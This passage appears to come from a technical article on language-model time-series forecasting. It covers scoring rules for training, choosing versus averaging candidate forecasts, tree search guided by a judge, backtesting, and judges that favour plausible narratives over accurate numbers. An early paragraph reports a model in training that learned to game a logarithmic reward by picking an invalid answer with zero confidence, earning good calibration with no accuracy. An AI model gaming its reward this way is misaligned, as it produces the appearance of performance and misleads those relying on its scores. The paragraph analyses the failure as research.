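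The scoring rule also affects how stable training is. A logarithmic reward has no lower limit, so one confident miss can dominate an update. Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score and suggests this is because the score has a fixed range. The logarithmic reward worked well in Turtel and colleagues' comparison of five scoring rules, but they had restricted every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the loss at about 6.9.

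*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports a failure of the logarithmic score that a cap would not prevent. In a toy task where the model chooses an option and states its confidence, training with this score taught the model to choose an invalid option with zero confidence almost every time, which gave it near-perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the Brier score, the model kept making real guesses and was right 34.4 percent of the time. Suppose the reward is one point for a correct answer plus the score for the stated confidence. An honest guess with a 10 percent chance of being right then earns about −0.23 on average under the logarithmic score and +0.01 under the Brier score, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under both.

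Training can become unstable for purely technical reasons. Mantic reports that larger batches of questions tended to destabilize training. It also warns that the software that writes the candidates and the software that updates the model can assign different probabilities to the same text. This mismatch biases the update, so Mantic applies a correction.

Guardrails also have drawbacks. Turtel and colleagues' guardrails can include a bonus for the quality of the explanation, which outcome scores cannot measure. A large bonus would reward the model for explaining a forecast well even when the forecast is worse.

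## Choosing among candidates before the outcome is known

The grid operator has eight candidates for next week and no outcome yet to score them against. It could have a judge read and score the candidates, then use the one with the highest score. It could test several forecasting methods on recent weeks, whose outcomes it already knows, and use the method that did best. Or it could combine the eight forecasts, for example by averaging them.

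### Selection and averaging compared

Averaging the candidates' forecasts is hard to beat. Four of the operator's candidates forecast demand of 41.2, 42.3, 44.6 and 47.0 gigawatts, which average 43.8. If demand turns out to be 43.0, the average forecast has a squared error of 0.6, while the four forecasts have an average squared error of 5.6. The average forecast's squared error is never higher than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and it is lower whenever the forecasts differ.

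How much averaging helps depends on how much of the error the candidates share. If they all rely on the same faulty weather forecast, averaging can't remove that mistake. Suppose the shared part of the error has a variance of 0.5, and each candidate adds an independent error with a variance of 1. The average of N forecasts then has an expected squared error of

0.5 + 1/N,

which is 1.5 for a single forecast and 0.56 for 16.

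The benefit of a judge depends on how closely its scores track quality. If scores and quality are both normally distributed, with correlation ρ, the top-scoring candidate is better than a typical one by

ρ × m(N)

standard deviations of quality, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 16 candidates m is about 1.77, so a judge with a correlation of 0.2 gains about 0.35 standard deviations.

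To compare the two methods, we define quality as minus the squared error. In this example, the squared errors of one question's candidates have a standard deviation of about 1.9. If they were normally distributed, the judge would lower the expected squared error from 1.5 to about 0.8. The true figure would be closer to 1.0, because squared errors can't go below zero. Averaging does better than either figure and needs no judge. Selection can do much better than averaging, but only with a good judge. A judge that always found the closest of the 16 forecasts would bring the expected squared error below 0.1, because it could pick a candidate whose individual error cancelled the shared one.

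### Searching through a numerical model's forecasts

In *LLM as Forecasting Planner*, a time-series foundation model generates all the numbers and a language model only evaluates them. The language model reads accompanying text, such as a notice that a factory will close, and uses it to decide which candidate forecasts to pursue. Neither model needs further training.

The method builds each forecast in stages, dividing the forecast period into at most eight windows. For the grid operator's seven daily averages, each window would be one day. With eight possible continuations per day, there are about 2.1 million possible weeks, far too many to score. The method therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs a fixed number of trials and concentrates them on branches that have scored well. Each of the 64 trials has five steps:

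1. The search follows existing branches until it reaches a point with no continuations yet.
2. The foundation model generates eight continuations for the next window.
3. The language model, acting as a ranker, decides whether the text is relevant to this window. If it is, the model ranks the eight continuations by how well they fit the text, and the software gives them weights of 63 percent, 23 percent, 9 percent and so on down the ranking. If it isn't, the software picks a continuation at random.
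4. The foundation model extends the chosen continuation to the end of the forecast period.
5. The language model, now acting as a judge, scores the complete forecast from 0 to 9. The software records that score at every branch along the path.

Where the text is relevant, the search follows the continuation with the highest value of

average score + 1.25 × w × √M / (1 + n).

Here w is the ranker's weight, n is the number of trials that have already followed this continuation, and M is the total number of trials for all eight continuations. An untried continuation has an average score of zero. The second term favors continuations that the search has rarely tried, but it is small next to scores that go up to 9. For the ranker's second choice, the term reaches only about 2.3 in 64 trials. If the first choice's average score stays above that, the search never tries the second choice in those trials.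 Unless the software rescales the scores, the ranker therefore has more influence than the judge over which branches the search explores.

### From 64 scored forecasts to one

The judge reads the text, the recent history and one complete forecast. It is instructed to work out what the text implies, compare the forecast with that, and check that the rest of the forecast is a believable continuation of the history. It writes two or three sentences of analysis and then a digit.

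With only ten possible digits, many of the 64 forecasts would tie. The software therefore looks at the probability that the language model gives to each digit at that position, rescales the ten probabilities to sum to 1, and computes the expected score:

s = Σ k · P(k), summed from k = 0 to 9.

Suppose the judge's probabilities for one forecast are 0.5 for a score of 6, 0.3 for a 7 and 0.2 for an 8, which gives an expected score of 6.7. Another forecast, with 0.3 for a 5, 0.6 for a 6 and 0.1 for a 7, gets 5.8. Both would have received a 6 if the judge had written only the most likely digit. Expected scores break such ties without giving the judge any new information about which forecast is accurate.

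When a task requires a single forecast, the method ranks the 64 candidates by a weighted average of each forecast's own score (two thirds) and the average score along its path (one third). From the top five, it returns the one closest to the geometric median of all 64. The geometric median is the series with the smallest total distance to the 64 forecasts, or the ordinary median when each forecast is a single number.

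Suppose the median is 43 gigawatts and the judge gives its highest score to a forecast of 47. If the other four forecasts on the shortlist lie between 42 and 44, the method returns one of those, which protects against a single overrated forecast. The rule is a compromise between selecting and averaging, since a shortlist of one would rely entirely on the judge and a shortlist of 64 would ignore it.

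### Results on two benchmarks with text

The paper tests the method on two benchmarks. Context-is-Key has 71 tasks in which the text supplies information missing from the history. Each method submits 25 forecasts per task, which together form a distribution. The error is a version of the CRPS that gives extra weight to the time steps the text concerns and penalizes forecasts that break a stated limit. Time-MMD pairs series from nine domains, such as energy and health, with written reports. It requires a single forecast, which is scored by squared error.

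The comparison method is plain best-of-N, which generates 64 complete forecasts independently and applies the same judge and the same shortlist rule. (On Context-is-Key it submits the 25 with the highest scores.) With Qwen2.5-7B as the language model, the errors were:

| Method | Context-is-Key | Time-MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos (foundation model) alone | 0.274 | 1.883 |
| Chronos with best-of-N | 0.277 | 0.754 |
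| Chronos with tree search | 0.260 | 0.744 |
| TimesFM (foundation model) alone | 0.254 | 0.863 |
| TimesFM with best-of-N | 0.256 | 0.782 |
| TimesFM with tree search | 0.245 | 0.772 |
| Language model reasons, then writes the numbers | 0.220 | about 2.5 |

The language model that wrote its own numbers had the lowest error on Context-is-Key, where the text is explicit, but the same prompt with three other small language models gave errors 27 to 134 percent higher than TimesFM's. On Time-MMD, some language models misjudged the scale. One health series is a percentage that runs from 0 to 8, but Llama-3.1-8B forecast numbers of patients and had a mean squared error of about 3 × 10¹⁴. The tree search avoids this mistake because the foundation model supplies the numbers. Adding irrelevant sentences from other tasks raised the tree search's error by about 2 percent, compared with 29 percent for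 the language model that reasoned and then wrote the numbers.

On Context-is-Key, best-of-N was no better than ignoring the text with any of the four language models. Tree search improved on both foundation models, by about 4 to 6 percent for Chronos and 1 to 4 percent for TimesFM. With Chronos, its error was lower than that of best-of-N by either 0.017 or 0.009, depending on which run is the comparison. The best-of-N run had an error of 0.277. A separate test replaced the search with 64 independent forecasts, which appears to be the same procedure as best-of-N, and had an error of 0.269.

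The large improvement on Time-MMD is weaker evidence of the judge's skill than it seems, because each foundation model's own result is a single random draw from its distribution. If that distribution is correct, a random draw has twice the expected squared error of the mean, since the draw and the outcome each add the same variance. Choosing a forecast near the middle of 64 draws would reduce the error considerably even without a judge.

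Chronos also produced some extreme forecasts on the agriculture series, where its error was 35.0, compared with 0.3 after the search. Without agriculture, the reduction in error falls from 60 percent to about 36 percent. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the median of the 64 forecasts alone, a comparison that would show what the judge contributed.

The TimesFM results support this interpretation. The judge's scores were almost unrelated to the accuracy of TimesFM forecasts, yet the error still fell by about 10 percent. Removing the ranker lowered the error slightly further, from 0.772 to 0.751. Most of the gain probably came from choosing a forecast near the median. With Chronos, higher scores did go with lower errors, but mainly at the bottom of the scale, so the judge could identify poor forecasts but not the best of the good ones.

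Tree search also took longer, at 81 to 121 seconds per forecast, compared with 22 for best-of-N and about one for a language model writing its own numbers.

### Testing on the recent past

A series' own history is another source of evidence. In *A Verifier from the Past*, Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) use a foundation model to produce a base forecast from the unaltered history and 51 variants from altered versions of it. One variant uses only the latest half, another removes the seasonal pattern, and another forecasts changes instead of levels. The method uses no text and no language model.

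To choose among the variants, the software repeats the forecasting task at earlier dates. It hides everything after a past date, forecasts the next H values, and compares them with what happened. Each variant's score is its average improvement over the base forecast, relative to the base error:

score = (1/m) Σ [base error(j) − variant error(j)] / base error(j), summed over m past windows.

Suppose the base forecast missed by 1.0 gigawatt in one past week and a variant missed by 0.8, and in another week they missed by 2.0 and 2.2. The variant's error was 20 percent smaller than the base error in the first week and 10 percent larger in the second, so its average score is 0.05. Dividing by the base error keeps volatile weeks from dominating the score, but it gives great weight to weeks in which the base forecast was almost exact. If the base error was 0.01 and the variant's was 0.1, that week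 contributes −9 to the average before dividing by the number of weeks.

The software keeps up to three variants with the highest positive scores and averages their distributions with the base forecast's, giving each equal weight. If no variant has a positive score, or there are fewer than eight usable past windows, it is supposed to return the base forecast unchanged. Choudhry and colleagues didn't always follow the eight-window rule in their experiments. On two of the three benchmarks, they used a lighter test when there was little evidence, with one past date per window instead of three. They used this test for a third of the tasks on one benchmark, BOOM, so the results provide little evidence of how well the fallback works.

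Choudhry and colleagues tested four foundation models on three benchmarks, and the method lowered average error in all 12 combinations. MASE fell by 0.5 to 1.0 percent on GIFT-Eval, 1.7 to 5.9 percent on BOOM and 1.3 to 5.0 percent on fev-bench. Error often rose on individual datasets, however. With Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval, the method lowered error on 55 datasets and raised it on 38.

Without the test, averaging all of Chronos-2's variants raised the error on GIFT-Eval by 5.0 percent, and averaging two randomly chosen variants with the base forecast raised it by 4.8 percent. An average is sure to do at least as well as its typical member, but many of these variants were much worse than the base forecast. The earlier calculation in favor of averaging assumed that all the candidates were equally good.

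Choudhry and colleagues also compared ways of using the test results, on 30 datasets with three models:

| Method | Average change in MASE | Worst change on any dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Best past variant alone | −1.8% | +27.4% |
| Best past variant averaged with the base forecast | −2.7% | +6.5% |
| Up to three variants averaged with the base forecast | −3.8% | +1.4% |

Averaging the winner with the base forecast removed most of the risk. The comparison probably makes the three-variant method look better than it is, because Choudhry and colleagues chose datasets where it had shown large gains. Even so, the difference in worst cases is large enough to favor averaging.

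### What past performance cannot show

The test is much better at finding variants that usually work than at finding the one that will work next time. For Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval, the median rank correlation between past and later performance was 0.63 for whole datasets but only 0.25 for individual forecasts. The second figure is close to the weak judge's in the earlier calculation. The grid operator could learn from last year's weeks that a shorter history usually helps, but not whether it will help in the week when a heat wave ends.

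On the 53 GIFT-Eval datasets long enough for the comparison, the method improved the CRPS by 0.4 to 1.3 percent. Choosing the best variant for each forecast after seeing the outcome would have improved it by 17 to 19 percent. Part of that gap is due to luck, but it also shows how much the best variant varies from one forecast to the next.

Too little evidence is another problem. On 41 datasets, Chronos-2's error fell by 0.2 percent when each series was tested separately and by 0.9 percent when all the series in a dataset shared their results. A grid operator with a short history could likewise pool results from several regions. Older evidence can also be less useful. On 15 datasets, the gain was 1.6 percent when the test used the most recent data, 1.7 percent when the data ended two forecast periods earlier, and 0.4 percent when it ended four periods earlier.

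This method has to be changed for language-model reasoning. The operator can't test any of its eight candidate traces on last year's weeks, because each trace is about next week's weather and holidays. It can instead test a prompt, a model or a judge, all of which can be reused on earlier questions. The best-of-k formula above would then give the expected error of the forecasts the judge selected. The operator should use only weeks after the language model's training data end, so that the model can't recall the outcomes, but this leaves fewer weeks for testing.

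### Why more candidates can make selection worse

Under the normal-distribution formula, sampling more candidates always helps. But the formula assumes that the judge is equally reliable for all candidates. In practice, a larger sample is more likely to include a bad candidate that the judge overrates, as Cobbe and colleagues suggested for mathematics. (One cause of overrating, a preference for plausible reasoning, is the subject of the next section.)

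Suppose one candidate in 100 is two standard deviations worse than average but gets a higher score than any ordinary candidate. The chance of having at least one in the sample is 8 percent with eight candidates and 47 percent with 64, and best-of-N then always picks a bad one. Combining this with the earlier assumptions gives:

| Candidates | Expected squared error of their average | Gain from selection (standard deviations) | Gain if 1 in 100 is overrated |
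|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.70 |

The averaging column leaves out the overrated candidates, but including them would have little effect because each has only a small share of the weight. With this judge, the operator should sample between four and eight candidates if it plans to select one. Averaging improves with more candidates, but hardly at all beyond 16.

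On Context-is-Key, the error of best-of-N rose as the pool grew, which *LLM as Forecasting Planner* attributes to outlier forecasts that the verifier overrated. Best-of-N was about 6 percent worse than tree search with 64 forecasts and 8 percent worse with 128. Tree search neither improved nor worsened with a larger budget.

Research on mathematical reasoning shows how a weak verifier can also damage the search itself. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared independent sampling with a search in which a verifier scores unfinished solutions. At each step, the search generates several continuations and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models and counted a problem as solved if at least one final solution was correct.

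The search did better than independent sampling when each produced a single final solution. On the MATH benchmark, with a verifier that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, independent sampling caught up at four solutions and led by about 20 percentage points at 32. Its lead was largest, at 33 points, on problems harder than those in the training data, even though search should help most on hard problems.

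In 77 to 89 percent of the failures, the search generated a partial solution that could have led to the right answer but discarded it because the verifier scored it too low. As the number of partial solutions grows, more wrong ones can outscore the right ones. Independent sampling doesn't use the verifier to generate solutions, so each sample is another chance to find a correct one.

Yu and colleagues then replaced the strict ranking with a random choice that favored higher scores. This raised by 2 to 12 percentage points the share of steps at which the search kept a viable partial solution. Even a version that chose almost completely at random beat the strict ranking. When a search can keep several branches, keeping varied ones may matter more than keeping the highest-scoring ones.

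These results don't carry over directly, because the grid operator needs one good forecast rather than a set that contains one. But if a search discards every branch in which the heat wave ends, all the remaining forecasts will assume it lasts, and neither a judge nor a median can correct that afterward.

### When the text rules out some futures

Selection is most useful when the forecasts fall into separate groups and the text shows which group is right. Suppose half the operator's candidates assume that the heat breaks and forecast 42 gigawatts, while the other half assume that it lasts and forecast 47. Their average, 44.5, has a squared error of 6.25 whether demand turns out to be 42 or 47.

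The squared error is zero if the judge chooses the right group and 25 if it chooses the wrong one. If the judge is right with probability p, its expected squared error is 25(1 − p), which is below 6.25 only if p is above 75 percent. Under absolute error, the judge only has to be right more than half the time. A judge given a new weather bulletin saying that the heat has already broken would easily meet either standard, but a judge given a vague report of changeable weather might not meet the first.

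The operator can also combine the two methods by rejecting candidates that contradict the text and averaging the rest. This makes the judge's task easier because it only has to identify bad forecasts, which the judge in *LLM as Forecasting Planner* could do with Chronos. If the text states a numerical limit, such as the maximum capacity of a power line, a few lines of code can reject the forecasts that violate it.

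Selection doesn't help if every candidate is wrong in the same way. Suppose an operator receives notice that a factory closure will halve demand in one district. A foundation model whose data included no such drop may not generate any forecast that low. The operator would then need a language model to write or adjust the forecast directly, despite the risk of errors in scale.

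## When plausible plans score higher than accurate numbers

A judge that doesn't know the outcome can still check whether a candidate's trace is clearly written, whether it discusses the right region and season, and whether the plan fits the recent history. Most candidates with accurate forecasts have these traits, but so do most with inaccurate forecasts, because the same model wrote them all from the same information. A judge that rewards these traits will therefore give high scores to many wrong forecasts.

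Suppose a judge's score is a candidate's accuracy plus three times its polish, where the two are unrelated and both measured in standard deviations. The correlation between score and accuracy is then 1/√10, or 0.32. On average, the highest-scoring of eight candidates will be 0.45 standard deviations more accurate than a typical one and 1.35 standard deviations more polished. The score still helps somewhat in choosing a single forecast, but training a model on the winners pushes it toward polish three times as hard as toward accuracy.

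Some details that make a plan look better also make its forecast worse. Each event in a plan comes with an estimated effect on demand, and including the event helps only if the error in that estimate is smaller than the effect. If a public holiday lowers the week's average by 1.0 gigawatt, an estimate of 1.5 is better than ignoring the holiday. If a football final has no effect, an estimate of 0.4 gigawatts adds an error. A plan that covers both events still looks more thorough than one that covers only the holiday.

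### A detailed story against a better number

Consider two of the grid operator's candidates for a week in which demand averaged 43.0 gigawatts. One trace describes Thursday's holiday at length, with offices closing early on Wednesday and families away until Monday, and forecasts 41.2. The other trace says only that demand should be slightly below this week's, and forecasts 42.8. To build training data, the operator gives each candidate a composite score

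S = w × J + (1 − w) × A,

where J is the judge's score from 0 to 1, w is its weight, and A is an accuracy score that falls from 1 for a perfect forecast to 0 for a miss of 4 gigawatts or more.

| | Detailed holiday story | Terse trace |
|---|---|---|
| Error (gigawatts) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy score, A | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Judge's score, J | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Composite with equal weights | 0.725 | 0.675 |

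The detailed story wins when its advantage with the judge, 0.5w, exceeds its disadvantage in accuracy, 0.4(1 − w). That happens when w is above 0.44, so equal weights already select the worse forecast. In general, the worse forecast wins when w is greater than

ΔA / (ΔA + ΔJ),

where ΔA and ΔJ are the gaps between the two candidates in accuracy and in the judge's score. If the holiday story had missed by only 0.6 gigawatts, ΔA would be 0.1 and a weight of 0.17 would be enough. If both forecasts had missed by more than 4 gigawatts, any weight at all would let the judge decide. When the operator has to choose a forecast for next week, there is no accuracy score, so w is effectively 1.

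The terse trace may have come closer this week by luck, but a judge's preference for detail remains even after luck averages out over many weeks.

### When written reasoning raised the error

Ahamed and colleagues use the term "narrative bias" for a model's tendency to invent a causal story that makes its forecast worse. They tested five language models in three ways. The models gave numbers only, wrote out their reasoning before the numbers, or searched for past events, predicted coming ones and then forecast. For Gemini-3-Pro, the MASE on the ten datasets was:

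| Dataset | Numbers only | With written reasoning | With event forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1.037 | 0.834 | 1.038 |
| Electricity use | 1.180 | 1.070 | 1.040 |
| Car parts | 0.821 | 0.672 | 0.646 |
| Grocery sales | 0.910 | 0.798 | 0.877 |
| Bitbrains (computer workloads) | 0.872 | 0.859 | 1.123 |
| Web traffic | 0.851 | 0.775 | 0.899 |
| Freeway traffic | 0.831 | 1.077 | 1.431 |
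| New York taxi trips | 0.677 | 1.147 | 1.010 |
| Amazon shares | 0.715 | 1.114 | 0.701 |
| Apple shares | 0.838 | 1.178 | 0.750 |

Written reasoning lowered the error on six datasets and raised it on four. For Amazon's share price, the forecast beat the naive method without reasoning but did worse than it with reasoning. Ahamed and colleagues say reasoning helps when a series has regular patterns and hurts when its movements are mostly random, as with share prices. That doesn't explain all the results, because reasoning also worsened the forecasts for taxi trips and freeway traffic, which follow strong daily patterns.

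Event forecasts also lowered the error on both companies' shares below the numbers-only level, so stories about share prices aren't always harmful. One possible reason is that asking for events from a known past period helps a model recall what happened.

The numbers-only prompt also presented the task as completing a pattern and asked for a quick answer, while the reasoning prompt told the model to reason over any supplied features, such as a precomputed trend and seasonal pattern. These features contributed to the error in the one case that Ahamed and colleagues examine closely. Gemini-3-Pro had to forecast Amazon's share price for seven trading days in July 2010. In its trace, the model describes a repeating seven-step cycle, a return to normal trading volume, and a trend that drops to zero in the last three days, which it dismisses as an artifact. It forecast a stable price, but the shares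 fell sharply after an earnings report.

The seven-step cycle has no obvious cause, because shares trade five days a week. Ahamed and colleagues present the benchmark's reference trace for the same case as the better reasoning, but it also keeps the "established weekly seasonality." The reference was accurate because it predicted that the price would open near $5.30 on July 23, down from $6.00 the day before. The pipeline that wrote it had searched for events in the forecast period, and Gemini-3-Pro had not. The case is an example of a fluent trace with a bad forecast, but it can't show that better reasoning alone would have predicted the fall.

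The largest failure came from event forecasts on Bitbrains, the computer workloads mentioned earlier. The increase quoted there for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1.12 to 5.46, comes from Ahamed and colleagues' text, but the 1.12 is Gemini-3-Pro's error with event forecasts. In their detailed results, Claude's error was 1.104 with numbers only, 0.938 with written reasoning and 5.469 with event forecasts, so the increase was slightly larger than quoted. All five models had larger errors with event forecasts than with reasoning alone, and four of them had a MASE above 4. Ahamed and colleagues attribute this to news stories unrelated to how busy the computers were. The benchmark's judge also found that many of these forecasts did not match their own reasoning, so irrelevant stories may be only part of the cause.

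### Higher scores with worse forecasts

The judge in TFRBench is Gemini-3-Pro, which rates each candidate from 1 to 5 on four criteria: use of domain knowledge, description of trend and season, relevance of events, and agreement between reasoning and numbers. Averaging the four ratings gives a composite much like the grid operator's. On car parts, adding event forecasts raised this average for all five models, but four of the five became less accurate:

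| Model | Average rating, reasoning only | Average rating, with events | MASE, reasoning only | MASE, with events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.81 | 3.86 | 0.588 | 0.688 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.96 | 4.28 | 0.494 | 0.502 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 3.50 | 4.25 | 0.672 | 0.646 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.85 | 3.44 | 0.571 | 0.935 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.05 | 4.21 | 0.579 | 0.616 |

For Gemini-2.5-Flash, most of the rating increase came from domain knowledge, which rose from 2.2 to 4.8, and relevance of events, which rose from 1.8 to 3.1. Naturally, a trace that discusses events scores higher on both. Claude Sonnet 4's average rating rose by 0.6, while its error rose by 64 percent.

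The car parts dataset is an extreme case. Across all ten datasets and five models, the average rating and the accuracy moved in the same direction in 38 of 50 comparisons. But this judge has a large advantage, because its prompt includes the values that were later observed. The remaining 12 comparisons show how much the other criteria can outweigh accuracy even with this advantage.

Ahamed and colleagues also report that higher-rated models have lower errors, and conclude that reasoning quality drives accuracy. The judge's access to the outcome explains part of this correlation. Differences in general ability probably explain more of it because, as Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge, a stronger model tends to write and forecast better.

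A correlation across models doesn't show that a judge can pick the most accurate of one model's candidates. Suppose a weak model's three candidates get ratings of 2, 2.5 and 3 and miss by 3.0, 2.8 and 3.2 gigawatts, while a strong model's get 4, 4.5 and 5 and miss by 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2. Across all six, higher ratings go with smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.88, but each model's highest-rated candidate is its least accurate. Pooling different weeks can mislead in the same way if the judge gives higher ratings in calm weeks, when every forecast is close.

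### A verifier that already knew the error

The verification agent that helped build the benchmark's reference traces is separate from the judge. Ahamed and colleagues plot the agent's scores against MASE, find that higher scores go with lower error, and conclude that the score reliably indicates forecast quality when a model is making forecasts.

But the agent sees each candidate's MASE, and its prompt ties each score to a range: 5 for a MASE below 0.5, 4 for 0.5 to 1.0, 3 for 1.0 to 1.5, 2 for 1.5 to 2.0, and 1 for anything higher. An agent that followed these ranges and ignored the trace would produce the reported correlation. The MASE also can't be calculated until the outcome is known, so the plot gives almost no evidence of how well the agent would choose between forecasts before then. A fair test would be to score the same candidates again with the MASE removed from the prompt.

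One published example shows how little the traces may have contributed. The pipeline wrote five traces about Apple's shares in November 1983. All five predict that prices will steady after a sharp fall, that trading volume will fall from a spike, and that the bombing of the US Senate that month will briefly depress prices. The resulting forecasts had a MASE of 0.106, 0.250, 0.776, 1.807 and 1.859. The first three scored 5 and the other two scored 2. These scores match the MASE ranges in the prompt, except for the forecast at 0.776. The agent's comments on the two rejected candidates still describe the reasoning as detailed and logical, but criticize the forecasts for contradicting it. Its comments on all five mention the MASE.

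In the first of three further checks, Ahamed and colleagues planted errors in 50 reference traces, such as invented events or context from the wrong domain. The average score fell from 4.22 to 1.34, and the agent rejected 94 percent of the altered traces. This shows that the agent can catch gross errors, but the grid operator's eight candidates all concern the right grid and the right week. A more relevant test would change a holiday's effect from 4 to 8 percent and see whether the score changed.

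In the second check, three human experts rated 20 samples without seeing the agent's scores or the MASE. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the agent's scores. With 20 samples, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. The experts' average ratings for traces that the pipeline had kept or discarded were:

| Criterion | Kept | Discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
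| Domain knowledge | 4.26 | 3.67 | 0.59 |
| Forecast | 3.88 | 2.72 | 1.16 |
| Events | 4.17 | 3.50 | 0.67 |
| Logic | 4.07 | 3.78 | 0.29 |

The experts saw a clear difference in the forecasts but hardly any in the logic, so most of the discarded traces evidently read as reasonable arguments. The experts may have known the outcomes, because the language-model judge's prompt describes its task as part of the benchmark's human evaluation and includes the observed values. If so, the difference of 1.16 shows only that people can recognize a bad forecast once they know the outcome.

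The third check used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score 100 summaries, half from successful forecasts, defined as those with a MASE below 1, and half from failed ones. Summaries of successful forecasts averaged 4.36, and 98 percent of them scored at least 4. Summaries of failed forecasts averaged 1.62, and none scored above 2. Ahamed and colleagues call this check blind, but they don't publish the prompt, so readers can't tell whether it included the MASE, the forecast or the observed values. The separation is suspiciously clean, because if Claude could sort forecasts this well from the summaries alone, it would be a far better selector than any other judge discussed here. The prompt may have included something that revealed the error, or Claude may have memorized the later values of these public series.

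Claude and Gemini-3-Pro also agreed closely as judges for the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This agreement rules out some quirks of a single model, but both judges could still share a preference, such as one for traces that name many events.

### How explanations affect other judges

Studies outside time-series forecasting can separate the effect of an explanation from the quality of the answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. For each answer, the study varied only the explanation.

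| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when given ordinary explanations, and arguments that used persuasion techniques lowered rejection by as much. Generic text didn't have this effect, and an explanation borrowed from a different question made the judges reject more answers. The judges were therefore responding to specific support for the answer. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when given explanations.

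The judges also became less likely to reject correct answers. Cai and colleagues separate a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general willingness to accept them. They measure the ability as

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected),

where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The averages in the table give a d′ of 0.54 without an explanation and 0.61 with an ordinary justification. Calculating d′ for each judge separately, Cai and colleagues found no clear average change. Explanations mostly made the judges more lenient.

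Leniency doesn't change which candidate best-of-N selects if every candidate comes with an equally convincing explanation, because all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. It causes problems when some explanations are more convincing than others, as with the holiday story and the terse trace, or when the judge's score has to pass a fixed threshold. A judge of forecasts may also be easier to sway than these models, which could check the answer against an image, because it has nothing comparable to check a forecast against.

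Reasoning that raters score highly may not indicate a correct prediction, even when the raters know the outcome. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to predict European Court of Human Rights rulings on freedom of expression. Three senior law students, who could see the court's own reasoning, rated how thorough the model's reasoning was. Across 60 rated answers, the correlation between thoroughness and correctness was 0.08, and the average rating was 4.27 for correct predictions and 4.20 for wrong ones. A prompt from a legal expert raised thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 but didn't improve the predictions.

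The study is too small to rule out a modest relationship between the ratings and forecast accuracy. The 60 answers cover only 22 cases, the court found a violation in 77 percent of them, and most ratings were near the top of the scale. GPT-5.4 did about as well as someone who always predicted a violation, so there was little forecasting skill for the ratings to reflect.

Raina and colleagues also had three language models rate the answers. The models agreed with one another more than the students did, but their correlations with the students' average rating were only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that such judges are consistent but not valid. However, the students' fine-grained ratings were noisy, which would limit the correlation for any judge.

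### What human rationales reveal about accuracy

The best evidence that written reasoning carries some information about accuracy comes from human forecasters. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 55,463 forecasts from a 2011–2015 geopolitical tournament, each with a written rationale. GPT-4o scored every rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns, such as using past frequencies, oversimplifying, or showing extreme confidence. A regression then combined the scores into one number, with weights fitted to the forecasts' accuracy.

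The combined score correlated at 0.19 with a forecast's accuracy relative to the recent crowd forecast. Among people who had forecast at least ten questions in a season, scores correlated at 0.51 with overall accuracy. Averaging over many questions removes much of the luck in single outcomes, so rationales are a better guide to a person's overall accuracy than to the accuracy of any one forecast.

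The scores were mostly informative about bad forecasts. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score, Brier scores improved by 0.09 from the lowest-scoring group to the third-lowest, but by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. The judge in *LLM as Forecasting Planner* showed the same pattern with Chronos.

The grid operator should probably expect a correlation below 0.19, because its eight candidates come from one model with the same evidence, while the people in the tournament differed in skill and knowledge. GPT-4o also saw each forecast along with its rationale, so some of the signal may come from the number itself, for example if a forecast of 99 percent was scored as extreme confidence. Even at 0.19, choosing the highest-scoring of eight candidates would improve quality by only about 0.27 standard deviations. Rejecting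 the weakest candidates and averaging the rest, as suggested earlier, suits this kind of information better.

Human ratings of quality predicted accuracy less well than the fitted score did. On the forecasts that people had rated, their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the fitted score. The ratings closely tracked the length of the rationale, with a correlation of 0.62, though length had almost no relationship with the accuracy of individual forecasts. In a later, independent dataset, the fitted score still predicted accuracy, with a correlation of 0.16, but human ratings did about as well on single forecasts, so the gap may depend on who is rating and how.

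### Reducing the judge's preference for a good story

The simplest remedy is to hide the prose and show the judge only the question, the evidence and the number. The holiday story then has no advantage over the terse trace. But the judge also loses any useful information in the prose, such as a holiday that the other candidates overlooked. And Cai and colleagues' judges were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw no explanation. A compromise is to have software convert every plan into a short table of events, dates and estimated effects, using the same format each time. The judge can then check the content of each plan without seeing how well it is written.

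Telling the judge to be careful is less promising. Cai and colleagues tried warning judges and asking them to answer the question first, and found limited protection that varied between models. In forecasting, a judge that answers first is another forecaster, so the operator could include its number directly in the average instead of using it to favor candidates that agree with it.

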